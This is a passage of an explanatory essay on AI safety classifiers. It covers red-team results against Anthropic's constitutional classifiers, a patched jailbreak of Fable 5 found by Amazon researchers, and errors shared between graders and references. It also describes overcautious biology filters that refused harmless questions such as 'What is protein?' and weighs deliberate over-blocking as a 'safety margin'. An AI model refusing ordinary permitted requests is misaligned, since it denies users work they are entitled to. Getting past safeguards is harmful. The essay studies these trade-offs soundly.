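Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one high-risk weakness. No method got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But one discovery is too few to rank the designs reliably. If the final design had been no better than the earlier one, which had 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, there would still have been about a 15 percent chance of a result this good.

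The reduction in computation is clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1 percent more computation when it protects Claude Opus 4, while the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 percent. The first version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent but raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic compares that increase with the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent and reports an 87 percent drop. The table suggests a smaller improvement, because it lists a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent for the earlier design, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

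Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a probe followed by a classifier that together block harmful cybersecurity requests.

### Filters tuned to ordinary requests

In the earlier example, a car designed to minimize ordinary errors would keep relying on its camera until vandals had altered about 1 sign in 120. A filter designed to minimize the number of wrong decisions would favor attackers in the same way. Suppose 10 in a million requests are dangerous and a filter refuses 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. For every million requests, it would wrongly refuse about 500 and stop at most 10 dangerous answers, so the developer would make fewer errors with no filter. The filter is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does at least 50 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is plausible for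 answers about weapons but not for mildly rude ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only harmless material. A car can have a similar margin if it requires more evidence to accept a higher speed limit than a lower one.

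Average success rates also poorly predict how well a safeguard will stop deliberate attacks, because an attacker can reuse whatever works, just as someone who alters signs can choose a road with an outdated map. Successful attacks spread faster with AI because anyone can copy a text that gets past a filter, whereas tape on a sign affects only the cars that pass it.

However, a developer can fix a filter for all users at once. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

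### References that contain the same errors

A map cannot expose a camera's mistake if the map maker took the limit from the same kind of camera. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one language model's answers as the key for grading others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct wherever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

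Knight and Leveson acknowledged a similar risk in their experiment. If all 27 programs had shared an error with the reference program, nobody would have noticed. Such an error could only have hidden more joint failures, which would have strengthened their conclusion.

The layers of Anthropic's safeguard also share a reference, because the team trained both on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. If the rules omit a kind of harm, both layers may miss it, even if their other errors differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly notes that, in software, adding models to a group does not correct a flaw in the specification they all follow. In the experiments, the probe's training labels came from another classifier, so the probe could also have learned that classifier's mistakes.

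These examples concern shared errors. None of the experiments measured the effect of an outdated or deliberately falsified reference, but the Welsh speed limits show how an outdated one could do harm. If a chatbot checked its answer about the default limit on residential streets in Wales against a page from 2022, the check would reject the correct answer of 20 mph and confirm 30 mph.

### False alarms

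Many drivers switch ISA off. Users of a public AI model generally cannot switch off its filters, but they can move to another model, and the developer can loosen them. The evidence so far is about developers loosening filters.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. When a filter is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch. The filters also lowered the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. But SecurityWeek reported that at least 95 percent of early sessions never switched to the weaker model.

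In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which reduced switches by about 85 percent. The filter still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic writes that it knew the first filter would frustrate users but released the model early while it worked on a better filter. The change is therefore weak evidence that complaints force developers to weaken their safeguards, and it does not show how many users left.

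An average refusal rate can hide differences between users. If 0.05 percent of requests were wrongly refused and the errors were spread evenly, a person who sends 50 requests a day would get a wrong refusal about once every 40 days. A biologist would probably get far more, much as a driver who stays in town sees more wrong speed limits than a car's score over 400 km suggests.
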